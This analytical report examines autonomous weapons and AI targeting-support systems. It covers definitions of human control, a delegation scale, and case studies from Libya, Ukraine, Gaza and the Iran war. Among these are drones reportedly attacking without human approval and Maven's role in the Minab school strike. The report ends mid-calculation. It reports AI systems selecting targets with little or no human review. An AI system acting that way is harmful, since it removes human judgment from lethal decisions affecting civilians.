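# Military AI Without a Human in the Loop: How Plausible It Is by 2050 and How It Could Be Verified

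## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and automatic guns to protect warships, both of which can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person. Since the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radars and dive onto them. AI has enabled software to recognise more things, including vehicles and people, and that software can now run on small drones.

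Militaries and their critics usually discuss these weapons in terms of a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. "Taking the human out of the loop" can mean very different things, from letting a gun shoot down a missile automatically to letting a computer order a nuclear strike.

### The targeting cycle

In the targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, soldiers find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack it, attack, and assess the damage. In a strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine, for example, a reconnaissance drone films a tree line and someone watching the video finds a vehicle. That person, or software that marks likely vehicles on the screen, identifies it as an enemy troop carrier. The reconnaissance drone tracks it while the attack drone flies out. A commander decides to attack, the pilot steers the drone into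 the vehicle, and someone checks the video to see whether the vehicle burned. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind one such strike, including an engineer who prepares the payload.

Software can take over most of this work without taking away the commander's authority. It can find, identify and track a target and fly the drone to it, while the commander still decides whether to strike. Terms like "in the loop" refer to the fourth step, the decision.

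People also make decisions before the cycle begins. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, distinguish three stages. Leaders decide to start an operation, staffs choose targets during it, and operators then use particular weapons against those targets. People can be in charge of the first two stages and absent from the third, so an army can truthfully claim that humans control its operations even when a weapon picks its own target.

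### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each attack. A human is *on the loop* when the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when, after activation, the system selects and attacks targets and no person approves the attack or can stop it in time.

A human on the loop needs enough time to intervene. A sailor with a hand on the off switch of a ship's gun is formally on the loop, but if the missile arrives in seconds, the sailor can shut the gun down but can hardly judge a single shot. Supervision can also depend on a radio link. If jamming cuts the video link to a drone, its operator goes from on the loop to out of it, unless the software breaks off the attack when it loses contact.

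*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and security journal Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's *semi-autonomous* weapons and "on the loop" to its *operator-supervised autonomous* weapons. The match is loose because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group of targets that an operator has selected, so a single approval can cover a dozen tanks. The Pentagon also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, which makes "autonomous weapon" a wider term than "human out of the loop", although people often treat the two as synonyms.

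People confuse autonomous weapons with *terminal guidance*, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the signal. If a drone's radio is jammed and it still hits an aircraft, a witness on the ground can't tell whether an operator or the drone chose the target.

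A *decision-support system*, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, proposes targets or plans for a person to approve and does not itself fire. Horowitz and Kahn argue that such systems are not weapons, since people decide whether to act on the output and pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons. Bondar and Mande, analysts at CSIS, want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that directs the force, because they think the lethal decision is made there. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Horowitz and Kahn are describing software whose proposals a person still accepts or refuses, while Bondar and Mande are looking ahead to software that will send its choices straight to the drones. Without human approval, targeting software and a fleet of ordinary drones together make an autonomous weapon, even if no single drone is one.

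### Two definitions that look the same

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines these weapons in almost the same words in its position paper, ICRC (2026), as those that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention".

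According to the Red Cross, an activated autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalized target profile, such as the outline of a tank. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

Read literally, the Red Cross and Pentagon definitions both cover landmines, because someone arms the mine and whatever steps on it sets it off. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists landmines among the old weapons that such definitions include. The Pentagon nevertheless excludes mines from the Directive, along with autonomous cyber capabilities.

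A homing missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Defense considers it semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. But the seeker may be unable to distinguish the intended ship from another of the same shape. Under the Red Cross's description of how autonomous weapons work, the missile could fairly be called an autonomous weapon with a very small search area. The American definition depends mainly on what the operator intended and the Red Cross's on what triggers the strike, though both lead to the same classification for most weapons.

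Neither definition is a ban. The Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the US Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this does not require a human in the loop. A person can satisfy the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to launch.

### One drone, four settings

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, gives three basic duties to those who plan and carry out attacks. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of *precaution* requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

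Suppose a commander wants to use a drone against enemy armour near a village. The drone carries a camera, an explosive charge and a small computer that can recognise vehicles. In this example, the hardware stays the same and only the software setting changes.

| Setting | What a person decided | What the software settled | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Piloted | Which tank to hit and when; the pilot steers to impact | Keeping the drone stable | In the loop |
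| 2. Locked on to a chosen tank | Which tank to hit and when | The steering over the last stretch | In the loop |
| 3. Attack any tank in a marked square | The type of target, the area, the time of launch | Which tank, and the moment of attack | On the loop if someone watches and can stop it, otherwise out |
| 4. Attack anything that moves in the square | The area and the time of launch | Which moving thing, and the moment of attack | As in setting 3 |

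The drone is much harder to jam in setting 2 than in setting 1, but a person still chooses the target. The more important change is between settings 2 and 3. Under the Directive, setting 3 is an autonomous weapon, even though a person specified tanks and drew the square. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not qualify.

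In practice, settings 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the Directive doesn't make clear whether they are still attacking the group the commander approved. A mission that began in setting 2 may therefore have moved into setting 3.

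In setting 3 the software does part of the work of distinction, well or badly, because a tank is nearly always a military object. Proportionality is harder to judge because the commander does not know at launch which tank the drone will hit, and so cannot know whether it will be in a field or beside a school. In setting 4 the software selects targets by movement, so it does nothing to separate soldiers from civilians and could hit a moving ambulance. Distinction then depends entirely on the commander knowing that no civilian is in the square or will enter it while the drone is flying. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on a similar attack near Bakhmut, in which "we know everything will be dead" inside the selected area.

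Real products also move between these settings. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission itself while an operator supervises, which puts the operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023, however, that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on both its capabilities and someone's choice to let it use them. The Directive's approval rules are a little stricter because they treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. An outsider could not tell from the airframe which mode a crew had used.

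### Why nobody has settled the definition

Lundgren and Wood sort the existing proposals into two camps. The Pentagon and the Red Cross share one of them, the "standard view", which is too broad. It covers mines, anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors, and read literally, it even covers combat dogs or a chatbot that picks foreign citizens to send propaganda to. A rule that suits one of these is unlikely to suit the rest.

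The "demanding view" reserves the term for more sophisticated machines. In 2017, British doctrine required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy homes in on radar signals but has no such understanding, so it fell outside the British definition while arguably meeting the American one. The narrow definition also let the United Kingdom declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, though later doctrine softened the wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose another demanding definition, which requires a machine that can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrote its rules in the field could never pass the legal review that states must give every new weapon, so the definition would settle the debate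 over a ban in advance. Their objection is stronger for weapons that alter their own rules than for those that change only their internal states, as many simple programs do.

They suggest giving up the search for a single definition. They start from a base definition close to the American wording, but limited to machines and extended to weapons that would qualify if they were working properly. Users can then add terms to suit their purpose, such as whether a weapon is used against people or equipment, or whether it is lethal or less lethal. This is sensible for analysis but less helpful for a treaty, because states must still agree on which combinations to forbid and would argue over the added terms instead of the definition.

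Despite this history, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main UN forum for these talks, agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on a characterization of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It covers weapons and other components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the person operating the system. This wording leaves much open, as the lawyer Aurel Sari shows in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the looser phrase "operating together", a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it is one of several in a network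 that might supply the target. Lundgren and Wood add that a system built only to hit equipment can also cause "loss of life" when debris from what it shoots down lands on a town.

How a rule defines taking the human out of the loop determines which existing weapons it would cover. Just Security also notes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

### Five levels of delegation

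Even a perfect definition would put the ship's gun and the nuclear computer in the same category, so this report uses its own five-step scale, shown below, to distinguish them. No government or treaty uses this scale.

1. **Stopping incoming munitions.** The Patriot and the ship's gun belong here. The target is an object already flying at the defender, and the Pentagon exempts most supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.
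2. **Attacking equipment in a bounded area.** The Harpy does this to radars, and the drone in setting 3 does it to tanks. People may well be inside the equipment.
3. **Attacking people in a bounded area.** This covers software that recognises soldiers, and also setting 4, since people are among the things that move.
4. **Running targeting across a campaign.** Software would choose and rank targets along a whole front for weeks and assign weapons to them, with no person approving each attack.
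5. **Strategic decisions, including nuclear use.** Here a machine would start a war, widen one or launch nuclear weapons.

The levels rank how much people hand over to machines, not how difficult the technology is. A program that launches a missile on a warning signal can be far simpler than one that tells a soldier from a farmer carrying a shovel. The levels also don't specify whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or absent. At level 1, a ship's gun may have a sailor on the loop or nobody at all, and much of the software that level 4 would need is already in use, with people in the loop to approve what it proposes.

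## Have weapons already chosen and attacked people on their own?

Weapons at levels 1 and 2 have attacked without a person's approval for decades, and nobody seriously disputes it. Small drones now do similar work to the Patriot and the ship's gun. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, describes Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy Russian drones without anyone approving each interception. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within a fraction of a second.

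The radar-hunting Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours, according to an article from the technology site The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A Harpy can kill the crew of the radar it hits, but it reacts to a signal that bystanders do not emit. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child in the street would not be carrying a high-powered radar, but software that recognises shapes in video might mistake the child for a soldier.

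The main dispute is about level 3 weapons that pick their targets by sight, especially when those targets are people. The best-known cases come from Libya and Ukraine.

### Libya, 2020

On 27 March 2020 Libya's government in Tripoli, which had Turkish support, announced an offensive against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that one soldier can carry and that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operator.

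The panel's wording does not fully support the announcements in several publications that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. Because of the "or", the passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 hit anyone. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, with an operator watching. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any autonomous attack. The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge took to be Haftar's soldiers, but the phrase directly follows a mention of his Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to describe losses of those systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, also cautions that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people.

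The panel did document that the drone was in Libya. Its table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a Turkish transfer and gives 27 May 2020 as the date of identification, two months into the offensive. The panel was investigating who had shipped arms to Libya, so the drone's software setting was irrelevant to its work. A better photograph would not have shown which setting was used. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The same table includes a Harpy, a much less disputable autonomous weapon.

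Turkish officials did not deny that the drone was there. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous military sources confirmed that Turkey's allies had used it several times. They said it flew itself to the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that an autonomous attack was technically possible, but that Turkish forces never engaged a target they could not identify with complete certainty. He also said that people controlled the flight to the target, which contradicts the anonymous sources. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator had to press a button to attack and could cancel any time before the strike.

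All of these people had an interest in the answer. Their accounts of the flight differ, but they agree that a person ordered each strike. The panel drew its account of the fighting partly from confidential military sources, so outsiders cannot test its claim about the programming either. Independent experts disagreed. Kallenborn thought the panel's text "heavily implies" that software had picked the targets. Jack McDonald, who lectures in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but doubted that anyone knew whether it had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to tell which weapon caused any particular death.

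STM, which has exported the Kargu to 15 countries, now promotes a mode of attack that its chief executive, Güleryüz, once denied using. In May 2026, it announced that 20 Kargus with live anti-personnel warheads had attacked targets together at a Turkish military exercise, under a single operator (STM, 2026). Güleryüz celebrated the "fully autonomous destruction of targets", and the company advertised software that distinguishes people from vehicles and attacks whichever suits the warhead. But the announcement also calls the targets "designated", so it is unclear how much the drones chose. The exercise is also not evidence of what a drone did in 2020.

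Libya was a level 3 case if Kargu-2s chose soldiers to attack, and a level 2 case if they chose trucks in a convoy. The published evidence is consistent with either but doesn't prove that either happened.

### Ukraine, 2024

The next claim comes from someone on the attacking side. On 10 June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control about two years earlier. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker whose remark about a selected area near Bakhmut appears in the previous section. Kokhanovskyy was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

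According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a crew sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Their software searched for targets, and he said, "Everything it sees will be killed". Drones with human pilots later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

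This is clearly an allegation of level 3, and it matches the fourth drone setting described earlier. Whether the alleged attack was lawful would therefore depend on what the crew knew about the area, including whether any wounded or surrendering soldiers were there.

The evidence is thin, partly because the drones were designed to send no video, so the crew could not watch the strikes. A piloted drone that arrives afterwards can film bodies and a wrecked truck, but on a heavily contested front, artillery or another unit's drones could have caused the same damage. The evidence that the autonomous drones were responsible would be much stronger if the crew knew what had been in the area before the launch, but it would still depend on the crew's account.

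Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he gains from a reputation for advanced ones, but his story also embarrasses his own government, which officially does not field weapons of this kind. Gerald Mako, who studies military AI at Cambridge, says in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. The journal's earlier *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the account the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing on its own decision, "if true". That seems right. Although it is still one man's account, it is better evidence than the Libya case because a named person describes a particular mission and its result.

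Even if the test happened as described, at most three of the ten drones could have hit separate targets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, puts the success rate of comparable drones without self-steering software at 10 to 20 percent, so "Terminator mode" may have done little better than ordinary pilots. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That would help explain why the test was a one-off, though secrecy or official disapproval would explain it equally well.

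### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station, 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, named them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

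Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone had no pilot. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage of this strike and others in the city told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Near the end of the flight, they said, it picked its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

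*NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, lists the evidence. Some findings prove much more than others.

| Reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for contact with an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | Steering through a fibre-optic cable, or a flight to coordinates set before launch |
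| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could analyse images on board | Whether it used them to navigate, to follow a target a person had chosen, or to choose one |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could stay on course by recognising landmarks | Who or what picked the target |
| Readable code showing the kinds of object it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks | On arrival the software looked for a type of object | Whether it could attack such an object anywhere, or only at the programmed station |

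The code seems better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia module, which Bondar called "the best proof". The module, a Jetson, is a general-purpose computer that Russia puts in several kinds of weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a Geran-2 attack drone, in a unit that UNITED24 Media links to possible AI functions but also to upgrades in signal processing and video streaming, which is most useful when a person is watching. The Insider reports another in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The missing antennas are stronger evidence than the module, although a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable does not need a radio either. Such a cable normally leaves a spool in the wreckage, and the published descriptions do not include one. A drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for code that recognises propane tanks. Together, the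 findings make a good case that the software selected something.

The case depends on evidence from drone wreckage. Ukrainian officials showed Kramer's newspaper the debris of two drones that had not exploded. Journalists photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that both were Jetson Orins. The company does not sell the module in Russia but said that resellers offer it widely. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kramer and Meduza attribute the readable code to the drone in the fatal attack, while The Insider attributes it to minicomputers in the wreckage of other drones.

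This matters less than it may seem, because an intact drone from the same campaign is probably a better guide to the software than fragments of one that exploded. Ukrainian investigators had also found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before 6 July, and Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But it means that outsiders have confirmed the hardware of two other drones, while the only source for what the code contains is officials from one side in the war.

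If the officials are right in every detail, people chose the city, the petrol station and the moment of launch. They also chose the type of object to attack by training the software on propane tanks. That left the drone to choose which object at the station to hit, but it flew into a wall before reaching one, killing three people. The title of Katola's (2026) article for the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, can be true, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the drone chose those three people as its target.

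The published findings do not establish whether the drone could attack only at the programmed station, so it is unclear whether it was an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. If it could attack only there, its operators had arguably selected the target and the software only chose where to aim, which would be close to terminal guidance. If it would have dived on any propane tank that its camera found near the end of its route, including one at a nearby clinic, the software was selecting targets from a general class, as in the third drone setting. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which sounds closer to the first possibility. In either case the strike was level 2 at most, with a civilian object as the target instead of a battle tank.

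Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, people decided to attack the station and trained the drone accordingly, and it would be wrong to blame the software for failing to tell a civilian object from a military one. The absence of a pilot mattered in the last seconds because, with no link to the drone, nobody could see who was near the wall, steer around it or break off the attack. A pilot might have done so, though one with orders to hit a petrol station might also have killed the same people.

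### What is routine by late 2026

Attacks like these are still exceptional. Most drones in the war either have a pilot or fly to preset coordinates, and when AI does steer, it is mostly on the final approach to the target. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS, or about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. The share has probably grown since, because self-steering raises the success rate to 70 or 80 percent, so one or two drones can achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that one company mass-produces a navigation module for $50 to $100.

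Target recognition is also becoming common. Bondar found that the software could lock on to a target from about a kilometre away in combat, and from two kilometres in good conditions. A drone that can recognise targets and steer itself has most of what it needs to attack on its own. Letting it attack without a person's confirmation is a much smaller technical change than adding either of those abilities.

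Assaults without infantry can look more autonomous than they are. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position with no infantry present. In a comparable assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people operated the machines by remote control.

Bondar concluded that people still made the decisions to attack, and that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Her definition was demanding: an autonomous system had to pursue goals by itself in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A quadcopter that attacks everything it sees would not meet that definition, but it would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's. Her study was published after the alleged test near Chasiv Yar but before the test was disclosed. Its dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers are good evidence of what units normally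 do, but they could easily miss one secret mission. They are weaker evidence about Russia, since the interviewees were Ukrainian and American.

More recent testimony supports this for Ukraine. *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (Radio Europa Liberă, October 2026) described drones that find, follow and destroy a target, and Ukrainian soldiers said that people still made the decision to attack. They have a practical reason for this. Bondar told GZERO Media that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but those who noticed the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

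Ukraine also has a stated ban, but sources describe its scope differently. Mako describes it as a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, which, read literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys by the thousand. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, which fits Ukrainian practice better. If that narrower ban was already in force in 2024, the test near Chasiv Yar violated it. When Bondar wrote, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so officials would have had trouble deciding which drones a ban covered.

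The government's position also allows experiments, since a military can test a weapon without fielding it. In the summer of 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from attacks by these systems. At the event where Kokhanovskyy described his ten quadcopters, other officials indicated that the government was already talking to defence companies about relaxing the rules.

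## When AI proposes targets and a person approves them, who decides?

On the Ukrainian front, people still confirm most attacks. AI has taken over much more of the target selection in decision-support systems, which formally keep a human in the loop for every strike. But an approval counts as a human decision whether the officer studied the evidence for an hour or glanced at a name on a list.

### From raw data to a strike

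Details vary between armies, but targeting software generally works in five steps.

1. The system takes in satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and databases of known sites. More than 179 data feeds flow into the US military's Maven Smart System, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).
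2. Software looks for possible targets. Image recognition marks objects that resemble vehicles or missile launchers. Other programs compare a person's phone records and contacts with those of known fighters and give a score for the resemblance.
3. The system merges the results, puts the candidates in order of priority and may suggest a weapon for each.
4. People review the list. Analysts compare each entry with other intelligence, lawyers consider whether an attack would be legal, and a commander approves or refuses it.
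5. A crew receives the coordinates and attacks. Afterwards, someone should check what the weapon hit.

Before reviewers see a list of targets, someone has to decide how high a score must be for the software to put a person on it. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and the software flags 90 percent of the fighters and, by mistake, 1 percent of everyone else. The list then has 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than half the people on it are there by mistake. Approval by reviewers who see only the score adds almost nothing, because to remove the civilians they need information the software did not use and enough time to examine it.

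### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of such software come from the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and April 2024. The Gospel proposes buildings to bomb, and Lavender proposes people. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham for the second article that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army had found from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

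The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name could have been breaking that requirement or applying it very loosely.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the claim about 20-second checks was probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be true, since commanders can set a low threshold and officers can then rush through the names. The public evidence does not show how common 20-second checks were. But if commanders knew of a 10 percent error rate and accepted it, they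 made the most important decision before officers reviewed any names.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew under pressure from its employees, and the data company Palantir took over (Defense One, 2026). Every US regional command now uses Maven, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

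Using AI to propose targets is appealing partly because it takes so few people. Before the war with Iran, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people. Kahn and her co-authors compare this with a cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff for similar performance. Some of the people no longer needed would have handled the target files and might have noticed something wrong.

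The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reported that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its software. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them.

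Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days takes seconds. He added that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike and when (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). No public evidence contradicts him on that point. It is much harder to establish what information the people making those decisions saw, or how often they rejected a proposal.

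Maven's image recognition has also been much less accurate than human analysts. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites figures from 2024 that put its accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for the analysts, and below 30 percent in bad conditions. Those figures are too old to show how well it performed in Iran, but they do show that the Pentagon was expanding a system whose proposals needed checking.

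### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

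The error began with old Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the site a military target. Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, derived its coordinates from that data, according to the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant databases were not linked, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. The school was on an approved target list, but early accounts differed on why. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said the military had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

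Accounts of AI's part in the Iran school strike have changed. In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause, according to Gizmodo. Former military officials blamed people in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command had trusted those recommendations too much. They also said Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

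Three sources told CNN in July that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software. If both this and the Bloomberg account are right, staff trusted the software's proposal to target the school while ignoring its warning that the data was old.

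The dispute over whether to blame humans or AI therefore rests partly on a false choice. People mislabelled the site and failed to correct the error. Maven apparently then recommended it as a target for the first day of the war, and people under pressure approved the strike. The same error could have led to the same strike without Maven, since the US military kept lists of Iranian targets long before it had the software. But a slower process would have given people more chances to look at the site, and they might have recognised it as a school.

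The published accounts do not establish whether Maven's image recognition examined the building or only repeated the label in the database. Reviewers would normally check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly for a computer comparison of satellite images, according to Semafor, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one. Claude's role is also uncertain. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the school. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

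David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. He is probably right, but that is little evidence of how good the decision was. The Pentagon's inquiry should be able to provide better evidence. However, Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to hold back its findings until after the November elections, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that they were still unpublished.

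### How many minutes does each target get?

The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets in Iran. It is still possible to work out what the reported pace would imply for a staff of a given size, under these assumptions:

- There are either 20 or 200 reviewers. The lower number is the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven cell. The higher is roughly the peak number of civilian-harm staff across the US military, before cuts of about 90 percent that Reader Supported News' *Pete Hegseth’s Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* describes. Neither is a reported number of reviewers for the Iran war.
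- Each reviewer works on nothing else for ten hours a day.
- One person reviews each target once, on the day of the strike.
- The reviewers see only targets that forces go on to attack, so they spend no time on proposals they reject.

Twenty reviewers then have 12,000 minutes a day between them, and 200 have 120,000.

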